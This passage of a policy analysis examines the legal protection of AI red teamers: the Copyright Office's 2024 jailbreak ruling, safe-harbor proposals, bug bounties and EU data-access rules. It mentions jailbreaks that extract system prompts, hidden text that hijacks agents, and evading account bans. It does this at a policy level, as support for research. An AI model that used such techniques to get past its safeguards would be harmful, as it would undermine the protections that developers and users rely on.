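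In its letter to the Register, NTIA (2024) disagreed about one kind of jailbreak, in which testers use a prompt to extract a model's system prompt, which its maker has trained it not to reveal. NTIA considered this circumvention. A company would probably have its best claim here, because people write system prompts, and a long one may be under copyright. The Register replied that jailbreaking, as the record described it, was unlikely to fall within Section 1201, but she did not analyze system prompts separately.

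### What actually stops the research

Even if the Librarian had granted the exemption, an AI company could still have closed a researcher's account, refused to sell her more queries, changed the model halfway through her study or withheld information about it. The Register concluded that companies' control of closed services, "regardless of the prohibition on circumvention", was what inhibited the research.

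Longpre and colleagues had warned that a promise not to sue does not prevent account suspensions. The Register quoted the researchers' own warning as evidence that relief from Section 1201 would not solve the problem.

The supporters' examples had the same weakness. *MasterKey*, a study of jailbreaks, ran only a small experiment on Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, partly because repeated attempts led to account suspensions. But the paper did not suggest that the researchers would have bypassed the suspensions if Section 1201 had allowed it. Midjourney banned Reid Southen, who opened two more accounts and finished his project. There was no evidence that Midjourney had threatened him with a Section 1201 claim.

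The supporters also said that fear of Section 1201 had a chilling effect, but they did not name a project dropped because of it. The Register wanted either concrete evidence of harm or an objective reason to fear a claim, though she did not insist on lawsuits or threatening letters. She found no such evidence or reason. Several studies in the record had tested jailbreaks on ChatGPT and other commercial chatbots without reporting any trouble.

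NTIA was more willing to believe the researchers, who had described a fear of legal action separate from their fear of losing their accounts. It supported an exemption and noted that breaking a user agreement may carry a lower penalty than violating Section 1201. The point is fair, since a researcher can have two reasons to drop a project, and removing one may help. Research that never happened is also hard to document. But the supporters only needed a few people willing to describe a project they had abandoned, and most of the evidence they provided concerned account bans.

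The Register saw a risk in granting an unnecessary exemption. If the government exempted good-faith researchers who use jailbreaks, a court might infer that everyone else who uses them is breaking the law.

### What the Register left open

A researcher who hacks a login system, for example through a back door, could still violate Section 1201. The Register did not decide whether AI models are copyrightable, or whether people who use a model through a website access the model itself or only a program that passes messages to and from it.

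The supporters gave no examples of research on AI built into a device, so the Register had no reason to analyze it. Yet Section 1201 is most likely to matter for this kind of research. Suppose a researcher buys a phone with an encrypted AI model stored on it and decrypts the model to test it for racial bias. Congress named decryption in its definition of circumvention. The security research exemption would probably cover her if she were looking for a security flaw, but it might not cover a test for bias.

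NTIA had asked the Register to interpret that exemption as covering at least some AI trustworthiness research, arguing that a discriminatory output can itself be a safety flaw. She declined, partly because nobody had petitioned to expand the exemption.

She also indicated that better evidence might not be enough next time. She would have "significant reservations" about an exemption intended mainly for other people's servers, which researchers have no legal right to access. High-volume testing costs the company that runs the servers money, and she would want to consider whether that cost might affect free or cheap services for the public.

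The Librarian followed the recommendation in October 2024. A researcher who is sued can cite the Register's reasoning, and a judge may well find it persuasive, but judges interpret Section 1201 for themselves. The Register also based most of her findings on the evidence in front of her, and a company could try to present stronger evidence in court.

Anthropic now adjusts some of its cybersecurity blocks for customers who pass a verification process. A company with such a program could argue that its safeguards require information, supplied with its authority, before a user can get certain answers. It would still have to show that the user had gained access to a copyrighted work, but it would have a better case than the companies whose services the Register considered in 2024.

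### Defeat or partial win

Much of the trade press reported a defeat, with headlines such as IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) and MLex's *US Copyright Office concludes ninth triennial without granting exemption for AI research*.

Harley Geiger, who had spoken for the Hacking Policy Council at the hearing, and his colleague Tanvi Chopra were more positive. Writing for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, they said that AI red teamers had "cause to celebrate" because the Copyright Office had found that using jailbreak prompts, creating new accounts after a ban and getting around rate limits do not by themselves violate Section 1201. A researcher who receives a threat based on that law may now have grounds to call it baseless. They also acknowledged that researchers still had no safe harbor and that breaking encryption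 for non-security research probably remained illegal.

Geiger and Chopra had a stake in presenting their campaign as a success, but their reading is the more accurate one for people who test online chatbots. The temporary exemption would have come with conditions and needed renewal every three years. A finding that the law doesn't apply has neither drawback, although it gives a defendant less certainty than a regulation would. The result was still a defeat for the researcher with the encrypted phone.

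### The rulemaking for 2027

The Copyright Office began the next round on June 9, 2026, and accepted petitions until August 24. On October 28, it published a proposed rule with ten classes of new, expanded or contested exemptions, according to its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026).

It is unclear whether AI research is among the ten. Gayed (2026), in *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One*, an investor newsletter, names only six, which cover captioning, disc playback, smart TVs, repair and two kinds of video game use. None of the six is about testing AI.

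The existing exemptions offer AI auditors little new. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* lists the security research exemption, and the Register intends to recommend keeping it in its current form, which would keep the condition about lawfully acquired devices or authorization. Gayed quotes the Copyright Office as confirming that academics may use the text and data mining exemption to compile training data for AI models, which helps them build their own models but does not give them a right to test anyone else's.

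Supporters of the proposed exemptions must submit their evidence by December 7, 2026. Opponents have until February 22, 2027, and replies are due on March 22. If one of the four unnamed classes covers AI research, its supporters will need the evidence that was missing in 2024, such as a project abandoned because of Section 1201 or an access control that researchers would have to break. Any exemption they win would last from October 2027 to October 2030. If AI research is not among the ten classes, its supporters will have to wait for the following round.

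## Legal and technical safe harbors for good-faith testing

The Copyright Office concluded that AI companies' control over their services was holding researchers back more than copyright law was. A company can give up part of that control by promising not to punish people who test its systems in good faith. A legal safe harbor is a promise not to sue the researcher, and a technical safe harbor is a promise to protect the researcher's account. Software companies were offering legal safe harbors to security researchers years before anyone asked AI companies for legal or technical ones.

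### Promises to security researchers

A software company that wants to hear about flaws usually publishes a vulnerability disclosure policy, which sets out what outsiders may test, how they should report a flaw and how long they should wait before publishing it. Many of these policies include a legal safe harbor. GitHub, which hosts programmers' code, treats research that follows its policy as "authorized" under the CFAA and the DMCA. It promises not to sue over accidental or good-faith violations or to report them to law enforcement, and it exempts the research from some of its other rules.

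The word "authorized" matters legally because the CFAA and Section 1201 both apply only to people who lack permission. A company that gives permission in advance therefore weakens any case it might bring under either law.

In 2022 HackerOne introduced a standard text, the Gold Standard Safe Harbor, so that researchers would not have to interpret a different policy for every company. HackerOne lists General Motors, John Deere and the US Postal Service among the organizations that protect security researchers. But like the Justice Department's charging policy, the standard text covers only research on security flaws, so it would probably not protect someone who tests housing ads for racial bias.

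### The Knight Institute's proposal for platform research

In 2018 Facebook spent several months considering the Knight Institute's request for a research exception to its terms of service. The company admitted that its terms sometimes got in the way of important work, but it refused the request, saying it could not tell good-faith uses of scraping and research accounts from bad-faith ones.

In January 2022 Alex Abdo and colleagues at the Knight First Amendment Institute proposed that Congress draw the line instead. Their white paper, *A Safe Harbor for Platform Research*, includes a short bill that would block both civil claims and criminal liability for collecting data from a platform, provided that the project met these conditions:

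- The researcher scrapes the data, receives it from volunteers, or collects it with research accounts.
- The data is publicly available, concerns ads and their targeting, or belongs to another category that the FTC has approved. Posts that anyone can see after logging in count as public.
- The project's purpose is to inform the public about a matter of public concern, and nobody uses the data for anything else.
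- The researcher protects users' privacy, takes care not to mislead them with research accounts, and does not give the data to a government.
- The project does not materially burden the platform's operation.

Kogan's Facebook quiz would have failed this test because his company passed the data to political consultants. The NYU Ad Observatory would probably have passed, since its volunteers donated ads and targeting information. AlgorithmWatch's Instagram study collected feeds that could include posts from private accounts, so whether it passed would depend on what the FTC approved.

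The bill protects any project that meets the conditions, whoever carries it out. The Knight Institute reasoned that people without formal credentials do much useful research, and that letting platforms or officials define "journalist" would weaken the protection. If a platform sued a researcher, she would have to show a court that her project met the conditions. Platforms could still put up technical barriers, but a researcher who got around one would keep her protection. The bill would therefore have removed most of the legal risk from the TikTok study, but TikTok's bot detection could still have ended the study.

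Senators Chris Coons, Rob Portman and Amy Klobuchar put the safe harbor text almost unchanged into their draft Platform Accountability and Transparency Act. Versions of the act, each with a safe harbor section, came before the 117th and 118th U.S. Congresses, but neither became law.

### The 2024 paper and open letter

On March 5, 2024, Longpre and colleagues applied the idea to generative AI in the same paper that compared seven companies' terms. Its 23 authors included the computer scientists Percy Liang of Stanford and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, as well as Reid Southen, the artist whom Midjourney had banned. They published an open letter at the same time. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 350 AI researchers and advocates had signed the letter by February 2025. The AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance (ARVA), a nonprofit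 that one of the authors belongs to, also backed it.

"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" keeps the Knight Institute's principle that legal protection should depend on how researchers behave, but it proposes voluntary commitments from companies, which do not need an act of Congress. The commitments would cover tests of released systems for any flaw, including every kind of output that a company's usage policy forbids.

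The open letter quoted in DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024) says that a legal safe harbor would "indemnify" good-faith research, which normally means covering researchers' losses. Under the paper's model text, however, the company does not offer to pay anyone's legal bills.

Under the legal commitment, the company promises not to threaten or sue anyone who does good-faith research and follows its disclosure policy. It makes four specific undertakings:

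- It will not bring a DMCA claim over the circumvention of technical measures.
- It considers the research authorized under the CFAA and similar state laws.
- It waives any terms of use that would prohibit the research, but only for that research.
- If somebody else sues the researcher, it will take steps to make known that she acted in good faith.

Under the technical commitment, the company promises to "make all reasonable efforts" not to penalize accounts used for good-faith research. Again there are four undertakings:

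- It will not limit research because the results may be against its interests.
- It will run an access program in which independent reviewers assess proposals openly and promptly.
- It will offer a transparent appeal to anyone whose account it restricts.
- It will reinstate researchers whom it finds it has wrongly penalized.

The legal commitment would remove the company's contract, computer-fraud and copyright claims against the researcher who sends two hundred jailbreaks about self-harm in an afternoon. Under the technical commitment, an automated filter could still close her account that day despite the company's reasonable efforts, and she would then have to appeal. Longpre and colleagues suggest 30 days as a fair timeline for appeals, which is tolerable for most academic work but too slow for a study of election information in the last week of a campaign.

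### What the researcher has to do in return

The researcher must test only the systems the policy covers and report flaws promptly. She must not violate anyone's privacy, disrupt the service, destroy data or spoil other users' experience. If a flaw exposes somebody else's data, she must stop testing, report it immediately and delete her copies.

The researcher also has to keep the details of a vulnerability confidential for an agreed period after reporting it, usually 90 days, and for longer if publishing them would break the law. Security researchers accept this delay because it often gives a company time to fix its software before attackers learn about the flaw. But the delay suits some AI findings badly. If a chatbot gives voters the wrong registration deadline, the public needs to know before the deadline passes, and nobody can exploit the error. A sensible policy would let the researcher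 publish such a result at once and apply the delay to jailbreak prompts that others could copy.

The protection a safe harbor gives a researcher depends on who decides whether she acted in good faith. In early 2024, Meta and Anthropic each reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide this in their policies for security research. Longpre and colleagues call removing this discretion the most important condition of a legal safe harbor. Under their proposal, as under the Knight Institute's bill, a researcher would have to be able to justify her conduct in court.

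### Approval by universities, or an appeal afterwards

A company has to decide within hours whether to suspend an account, whereas a court has longer to decide a lawsuit. The paper therefore proposes two ways to identify researchers.

In the first version, AI companies would let universities, nonprofits or government bodies approve researchers on their behalf. Each institution would receive API keys, the codes that identify a customer's programs, and would be responsible for any misuse traced to its keys. The paper proposes starting with the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), a US government program through which AI companies already donate credits to researchers. It cites the University of Michigan's role in reviewing access to Meta's data as a precedent. It acknowledges that companies could undermine the system by choosing only a few partners or excluding their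 critics.

A company that will not delegate approval could let researchers register their plans and appeal if it suspends them. The registration form would record the researcher's name, API key, institution, timeline and any forbidden topics that she intends to test. When the company's filters flagged an account, its staff would look for a matching form. Without one, they could suspend the account. With one, they would ask three questions:

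- Does the account belong to someone at a recognized research institution?
- Do the violations fit the registered topics and dates?
- Is there any evidence that she broke the disclosure policy, for example by publishing a flaw without reporting it first?

If the answers favored the researcher but the company was still worried, it could suspend her and contact her supervisor or institution. She could then appeal, ideally to an impartial reviewer, and the company might ask her department whether it supported the work.

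The question about institutions excludes people whom the legal safe harbor would protect. Southen, a co-author of the proposal, had no university backing when he tested Midjourney, so he might have failed at the first step. The paper suggests adding nonprofits with a record of trusted research, but that would not help a journalist or an artist working alone.

Registration also lets the company identify auditors' accounts. A company that wanted a good result could give those accounts better answers than the public gets, and outsiders would have trouble noticing. Researchers could check for this by repeating part of the study through ordinary accounts, but without the same protection.

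### The argument for safe harbors

The case for these commitments has four premises:

1. Outside testing finds flaws that companies miss.
2. Companies' current terms deter such testing.
3. If protection depends on judging a person's conduct afterwards, it gives no cover to misuse.
4. Voluntary promises are enough to protect researchers.

Longpre and colleagues support the claim that companies miss flaws with a long list of jailbreaks and other weaknesses that outsiders have published. The list does not prove that the companies were unaware of them, since AI companies employ red teamers too. Facebook's archive of political ads is a more convincing example. Facebook said the archive was comprehensive, but the NYU researchers showed that it lacked tens of thousands of ads, as the Knight Institute recounts. Longpre and colleagues also note that no leading AI developer had published evaluations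 of its safeguards that outsiders could reproduce, so nobody outside could tell what the companies already knew. This lack of public evidence is a good reason for outside testing even when a company knows about a flaw, because its users may not know about it.

The evidence that terms of service deter research is mixed, since several of the jailbreak studies presented to the Copyright Office reported no trouble. Account suspensions have interrupted some work, whereas lawsuits by AI companies against researchers are still mostly a fear. The technical safe harbor is therefore more urgent than the legal one. A legal promise can still help, because some institutions review studies before they start. Klyman and colleagues point out that these reviews might block research that breaks a company's terms, and a written waiver would remove that objection.

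### Bad actors and the cost of review

In 2018, Facebook worried that anyone could claim to be a researcher. In a lawsuit, a court would check that claim against what the person did. Someone who sold a jailbreak or used it to commit fraud would not meet the safe harbor's conditions and could still be sued. Judging conduct afterwards works well for legal claims because the company loses little by waiting for the facts.

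The principle that Longpre and colleagues borrow from the Knight Institute works less well for accounts, because a ban is useful mainly when it is fast. If a stranger asks for help with a pathogen, the company cannot wait three months to see whether he files a report. Longpre and colleagues accept that telling researchers from malicious users is the hard part of a technical safe harbor, and that a company may need to review exemptions in advance. Their proposal for accounts therefore relies partly on vetting people.

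A technical safe harbor adds less danger than it may seem to, because it would not switch off a model's safeguards. An approved tester would get only what her jailbreaks managed to extract. A dishonest tester would gain more time to keep trying. The authors also acknowledge that the trade-off between wider research and misuse needs more empirical study than they gave it.

Review also costs money. Anthropic probably receives too many ban appeals to send each one to an independent panel. Pre-registration would help because staff could give extra attention to the small number of flagged accounts with a research plan on file. Delegating approval to universities would shift much of the cost to them. They might hesitate to accept it if they were also held responsible for misuse, and they could end up being stricter than the AI company.

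### Promises that a company can take back

If a safe harbor lets the company alone decide whether a researcher acted in good faith, the company can read an embarrassing report and then decide that the researcher did not. Such a safe harbor may still reassure someone who reports a login flaw privately, but it offers much less assurance to someone who intends to criticize the company in public.

The company can change its policy even without the clause. It would have a weak case if it sued over testing it had authorized at the time, and HackerOne says a safe harbor must not be removed retroactively once it applies. But a researcher planning a two-year study has no guarantee that the policy will still cover the second year.

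A company's promise not to take legal action against testers does not stop other people from suing them. A film studio can still sue an artist who prompts an image generator to reproduce scenes from its film, and a website owner can still sue a tester if an AI agent breaks into the site during a test. The company can confirm that the tester acted in good faith, which might help her in court, but it cannot release her from someone else's claim.

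These are serious gaps in the argument that voluntary promises are enough. Klyman and colleagues, who made that argument, no longer rely on it entirely. In February 2025 they wrote that policymakers should mandate safe harbors if AI companies did not adopt them. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has since added terms against retaliation.

### What no company can waive

A company can waive its own right to sue a tester, but only the state can promise not to prosecute. The company's permission may help the tester against a computer-fraud charge, since that offense depends on a lack of authorization, but it does not protect her if the output itself is illegal.

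This problem is most acute for image generators. To find out whether a model will produce sexual images of children, a tester has to ask for them, and if the safeguards fail, she may have created and possessed material that the law bans outright. Longpre and colleagues warn that knowingly prompting a model for some kinds of content can be a crime in certain jurisdictions, even when the purpose is red teaming. They recommend that governments publish clear guidelines and, where appropriate, create safe harbors for responsible testing. A government could do this through a policy statement, as the US Justice Department did for security research in 2022, but only a statute would guarantee the protection.

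In November 2025 the UK government proposed amending its Crime and Policing Bill to let ministers authorize AI developers and child-protection groups, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test whether models can generate child sexual abuse images. Restricting this work to authorized bodies is easier to justify than restricting research on bias or misinformation, because the test itself can produce the harmful material. An academic or journalist without authorization would still face legal risk, even when testing in good faith.

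### The 2025 proposal for reporting flaws

Researchers with legal protection still need somewhere to report their findings. In March 2025, 34 authors, again led by Longpre, published *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which proposes a reporting system for flaws in general-purpose AI. Longpre and Appel explain in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that many researchers do not report the flaws they find. Others tell only one developer, although the same flaw often affects similar models from other companies.

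The group designed a standard flaw report. In it, the researcher names the system, records when she tested it, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and identifies the policy it violates. For harmful outputs, she should also measure how often they appear in response to relevant prompts. A single harmful reply might be a fluke, but if the system fails in 40 of 100 attempts, the company can reproduce the problem and work to lower the rate.

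The group also wants companies to pay "flaw bounties" that cover safety and trustworthiness as well as security, and to replace the usual email address with a reporting system. Testers could use it to report a flaw anonymously and stay in contact while the company reproduced and fixed it.

The largest new institution would be a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would receive reports of flaws and pass them to everyone who might need to act, such as the developers of similar models and the firms that build products on them. If a string of gibberish defeated the safeguards of five companies' chatbots, one report could reach all five. But telling more people about a flaw before anyone has fixed it increases the chance of a leak. Longpre and Appel acknowledge that early disclosure is riskier when several models share a flaw, and the center would have to decide whom to tell first.

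When OpenAI launched its first bug bounty in April 2023, it gave a reason for treating AI flaws differently. According to TechTarget, OpenAI wrote on the program's page that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". That is often true, since a company may have to retrain a model to change its behavior and may only reduce the problem. This is a good reason not to set a fixed 90-day deadline for repairs, but a much weaker reason not to reward the report.

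The 2025 proposal also offers researchers stronger legal protection than the Knight Institute's bill. Under the bill, a researcher who was sued would have to show that she had followed the rules. Longpre and Appel want companies to take legal action only if there is evidence that she broke them.

### HackerOne's framework

On January 20, HackerOne (2026) announced its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, which provides standard wording for the legal part of these proposals. Any organization that runs a program on its platform can adopt the text and display a badge.

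A company that adopts HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* gives good-faith research a limited exemption from conflicting terms of service. It promises not to sue or report the researcher, even if she bypasses technical measures that protect the AI system. If somebody else takes legal action against her, the company will state on request that she acted in good faith. The promise covers only systems the company owns or controls, and only research reported to it while the program is active.

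The definition of good faith is broader than the Justice Department's. It covers testing for a flaw, a vulnerability or an "unintended outcome", which would include most jailbreaks. But the researcher must use the results primarily to promote the security or safety of the system or "those who use such AI system". When an employer uses AI to rank job applicants, the applicants are not obviously users of the system, so a cautious lawyer might doubt whether the text protects someone who tests the system for racial bias. HackerOne advises researchers to ask the company before doing anything the policy does not clearly cover.

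HackerOne says in its guidance that a company should not decide alone whether research was in good faith, and that the company and the researcher should look to established best practices if they disagree. The guidance doesn't name a judge or arbitrator, so an unresolved dispute could still end in court.

The text contains no technical safe harbor. A researcher could argue that the exemption from the terms of service leaves the company no reason to ban her, but the company does not promise to keep her account open or restore it. Adopting the text also does not change a program's scope. New programs get the security version by default, but companies have to opt in to the AI version. After that, only HackerOne's staff can switch it off, which makes a sudden withdrawal less likely.

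### Which AI companies have adopted what

In July 2023 several leading AI companies promised the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report flaws. Since then, they have mostly expanded reward programs, which pay for selected findings, and have been slower to offer general protection for testing.

| Company | Date | Protection or program | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere | By March 2024 | Permission to attack its API for research | No explicit promise not to sue |
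| Meta | By March 2024 | Legal protection for security research, including leaks of Llama 2's training data | Meta alone judged good faith |
| Anthropic | By March 2024 | Legal protection for security research | Anthropic alone judged good faith |
| OpenAI | January 2024 | Legal protection extended to some research on model safety | Unclear scope |
| Anthropic | August 2024 | Rewards for jailbreaks that work across many topics | By invitation |
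| OpenAI | March 2026 | Rewards for safety flaws in its products | Jailbreaks excluded |

In late January 2024, after reading an early draft of the safe harbor paper, OpenAI extended its legal protection to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Longpre and colleagues considered this the closest any of the seven companies came to a full legal safe harbor, though they could not tell exactly what it covered. The word "academic" could exclude journalists and independent researchers. OpenAI's usage policies now forbid "unsolicited safety testing", so a researcher would be unwise to rely on the 2024 wording without first asking the company.

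Google's position in early 2024 is less clear. The paper's text lists Google among the companies that offer some legal protection for security research, but its comparison table does not. The paper found no safe harbor at Inflection or Midjourney.

Anthropic invited experienced testers to apply for its first jailbreak bounty by August 16, 2024. It later gave participants early access to safeguards for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and offered up to $25,000 for a jailbreak that consistently defeated them, according to Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. This went further than a safe harbor in that testers saw a defense before its release. However, Anthropic limited the testing to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so the program did not help people who wanted to test other subjects, such as how Claude talks to lonely teenagers.

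Anthropic excludes jailbreaks and harmful content from its public bug bounty and asks people to report them by email. It reserves final and sole discretion to decide what counts as good faith, though it says it will generally presume good faith in people who follow the rules. CyberScoop reported in January 2026 that Anthropic's disclosure policy permits security researchers to take only the steps needed to prove that a vulnerability exists. An auditor who has to repeat a prompt hundreds of times to measure a failure rate would struggle to comply if the company applied the same rule to her.

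HackerOne names Anthropic as a customer, but this does not mean Anthropic has adopted the AI safe harbor. The listing for Anthropic's older disclosure program, now closed, included the security safe harbor, but the entry for the AI safe harbor was blank. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI responded when CyberScoop asked them to comment for its article on the framework.

OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty on March 25. It pays for flaws such as hidden text that takes over a user's AI agent, if the attack works at least half the time. It excludes jailbreaks, which OpenAI handles through occasional private campaigns. OpenAI says testers in its biology program have to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement, so they may not be free to publish what they find.

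The public program accepts reports of ways to evade OpenAI's account bans, and a researcher could earn a reward for such a report. But the announcement describes no way for a researcher banned by mistake to regain access.

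## Laws that require companies to give access

A safe harbor protects a researcher from punishment for testing a system she can already reach, but the company can still withhold whatever it does not offer the public. The Knight Institute's bill would have stopped Facebook from suing the NYU researchers, but Facebook could still have refused to give them its ad-targeting data. An entitlement obliges a company to give a researcher access, but a platform that must send her a dataset may still ban her for running test accounts.

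The most developed entitlement so far is Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied to large platforms since 2023.

### How Article 40 works

The DSA puts its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The European Commission designates these services and can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Researchers can use Article 40 to study "systemic risks" in the EU, which include the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, fundamental rights, public security, minors and users' health.

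| | Public data: Article 40(12) | Internal data: Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Posts that any user can see | Records of what the platform recommended to people |
| Who can apply | Researchers independent of commercial interests, with or without an institution | The same, but only through a research organization |
| Who decides | The platform | A national regulator |
| Open since | 2023 | October 29, 2025 |

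Researchers who want public data apply directly to the platform. They must disclose their funding, show that they can keep the data secure, and ask only for the data their project needs. The platform must then give them access "without undue delay", and in real time where technically possible.

Internal data can include company documents as well as recommendation histories, according to the Weizenbaum Institute, a research center in Berlin. To get it, she has to become a vetted researcher:

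1. She applies through an online portal that the Commission runs, names the data she wants and explains why she needs it. She also has to commit to publishing her results, as HAKOM's *Verified Researchers and Data Access*, a guide from the Croatian regulator, explains.
2. A Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator for the DSA, checks whether she qualifies. She can apply in her own country, but the coordinator where the platform has its EU base makes the decision. For most large platforms that is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán.
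3. If the coordinator approves, it sends the platform a formal request for the data.
4. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, on one of two grounds. It can reply that it does not have the data, or that access would seriously endanger the security of its service or its confidential information, particularly trade secrets. It must also propose another way to meet the request.
5. The coordinator has another 15 days to decide. If the platform still objects, it can ask for mediation.

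The Commission detailed this procedure in July 2025 in a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. The act created the portal, set deadlines, and required platforms to publish catalogs of the data they hold. According to an analysis in Tech Policy Press, the process can take up to 175 working days, or close to nine months, with an answer on the application itself after about four months. A doctoral student can plan around that, but a team that wants to study an election campaign would have to apply before the campaign's issues were known.

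*Unpacking the EU's Digital Services Act Delegated Regulation on Data Access* (Van de Kerkhof, 2025) argues that the catalogs may be incomplete and that platforms' objections are hard to verify. Researchers are unlikely to request a dataset they have never heard of. If a platform objects that the data would reveal a trade secret, the coordinator has to judge the claim largely on the platform's description.

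### What researchers have received

By May 19, 2026, the coordinators had received 49 applications for internal data, mostly from people who wanted to study social media. According to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026), they were still assessing these applications almost seven months after the procedure opened. The procedure had not yet produced any research, though it was too early to call it a failure.

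The rule on public data has a longer record, much of it involving X. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million under the DSA, €40 million of it for obstructing researchers. The next month, US lawmakers published the Commission's reasoning, presenting it as evidence of censorship. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) reports that for five months after the duty began, X had no process for assessing researchers' applications and approved none. X later had three employees working on them part-time. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7% of applications, and some accounts have since given that month's figure as its overall rate.

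The Commission rejected several of X's reasons for denying researchers access. X could not require an institutional affiliation, exclude researchers outside the EU, or refuse a study of elections worldwide if the comparison helped explain risks in Europe. It also could not send rejected applicants to its paid plans, where equivalent data cost $5,000 a month.

The Commission also found that a contractual ban on scraping directly contradicts Article 40(12), at least for public data and eligible researchers. Marsh and Seiling, who both work for groups that want more access, read the decision as letting these researchers scrape without asking first. If X blocked a researcher, she would have to show that she qualified. The Knight Institute asked Facebook for this exception in 2018, and a regulator can now impose it in the EU.

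X promised to change its terms accordingly, offer free access and process applications faster. The Commission accepted the plan in July 2026 and gave X six months to carry it out, although the board of national regulators had found the plan insufficient, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). An outside auditor will check the changes. X has agreed to drop its contractual ban on scraping but not to switch off its bot detection, which may still block researchers who have a right to scrape.

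Approved researchers may also receive poor data. *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026) reports a test of Meta's and TikTok's research tools. The team ran test accounts during the 2024 US and 2025 German elections, recorded everything that Instagram and TikTok sent to those accounts, and then looked for the same posts through the research tools.

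On Instagram, 49.35% of the posts were missing because their accounts had too few followers to count as public under Meta's rules. Between 17.7% and 23.3% of the TikTok posts became unavailable within weeks, often because they had violated TikTok's terms. The rate was about twice as high for political content. TikTok's tool supplied 32 of the 186 data fields that its website sends to a browser. The missing fields included labels showing that TikTok had moderated a post or reduced its reach, which an auditor of the algorithm would especially want.

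Researchers who rely on the official tools will therefore miss many of the posts that broke the rules, and may underestimate how many there were. Bekavac and Palmieri could measure the gap only because they had collected their own data. Their result is a strong reason to protect scraping even where a platform offers an official tool.

In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too hard for researchers to get public data. These findings are not final, and the companies can respond to them.

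### The Berlin cases against X

A regulator can take years to act. X's failures began in 2023, and its deadline for fixing them is in January 2027. Researchers who need data sooner have tried suing.

Democracy Reporting International (DRI), a Berlin nonprofit that studies online debate around elections, wanted X's public data before the German election of February 2025. It sued on February 4 with the Society for Civil Rights, a litigation group, and the Berlin Regional Court ruled in its favor in less than 72 hours (Euronews, 2025). But X contested the order, and the court lifted it after a hearing in May, so X did not have to hand over anything. According to heise online's *Data access for researchers*, the judges accepted that DRI could rely on the EU's Digital Services Act but did not think the case was urgent enough for an interim order, because DRI had waited too long before going to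 court.

For the Hungarian election of April 2026, DRI set X strict deadlines for providing data and sued as soon as X refused. A different judge at the same court held that German courts had no jurisdiction, which would have forced the nonprofit to sue in Ireland, where lawsuits are expensive. On February 17, 2026, the Berlin Court of Appeal reversed that ruling. It treated the denial of data as a tort, and EU rules let the victim of a tort sue where the harm occurred. The court ordered X to provide public data through its API until June 30, without a quota.

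The court rejected X's arguments that only individuals could be researchers and that DRI was an activist organization with political objectives. It also held that Article 40(12) gives researchers a right they can enforce themselves, without waiting for the Commission. Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering (2026), in *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*, believe this is the first court anywhere to recognize such a right. They work for DRI and the litigation group, so they have reason to stress the victory, but they concede that other German courts do not have to follow the ruling.

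The ruling was quick for a court, but it came about eight weeks before the vote, which left little time to warn voters about a network of fake accounts.

### ChatGPT as a search engine

On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, which made it the first AI chatbot subject to these duties. OpenAI had declared 159.1 million monthly users in the EU. The label doesn't fit a chatbot well, but *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) notes that the DSA has no separate category for very large AI services.

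OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the Digital Services Act, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Rijo (2026) reports in *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* that the Commission considers ChatGPT a hybrid service because it answers prompts partly by searching the web. OpenAI might argue that its duties cover only the answers that involve a search.

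The rule on public data will probably help less with ChatGPT than with X, because conversations with a chatbot are private. The procedure for internal data looks more promising. A vetted researcher could ask for a sample of ChatGPT's answers to questions about voting from the weeks before an election, with personal details removed. Nobody outside OpenAI can collect those answers with test accounts. But Article 40 only gives researchers a right to data, so a red teamer would still need OpenAI's permission to use jailbreaks.

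### The AI Act and its code of practice

The EU regulates AI models under a separate law, the AI Act. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations. Companies must evaluate models that pose systemic risk, including through adversarial testing, but they can use their own staff to do this.

The voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further. Companies that follow it can more easily show that they comply with the act. Under the safety and security chapter, signatories agree to let qualified outsiders evaluate a model in addition to running their own tests. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they searched early and found nobody qualified.

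After release, signatories also promise an adequate number of independent external evaluators "adequate free access" to three things:

- the most capable version on the market
- its chain of thought, the reasoning text it generates before answering
- the version with the fewest safeguards

"Free" here means without charge. The company publishes selection criteria and chooses which evaluators get access, and the code does not specify how many evaluators are adequate.

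Signatories also agree not to take "any legal or technical retaliation" against these evaluators for testing or for publishing their findings. The phrase covers account bans as well as lawsuits, so it combines the two safe harbors that Longpre and colleagues requested in 2024. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days.

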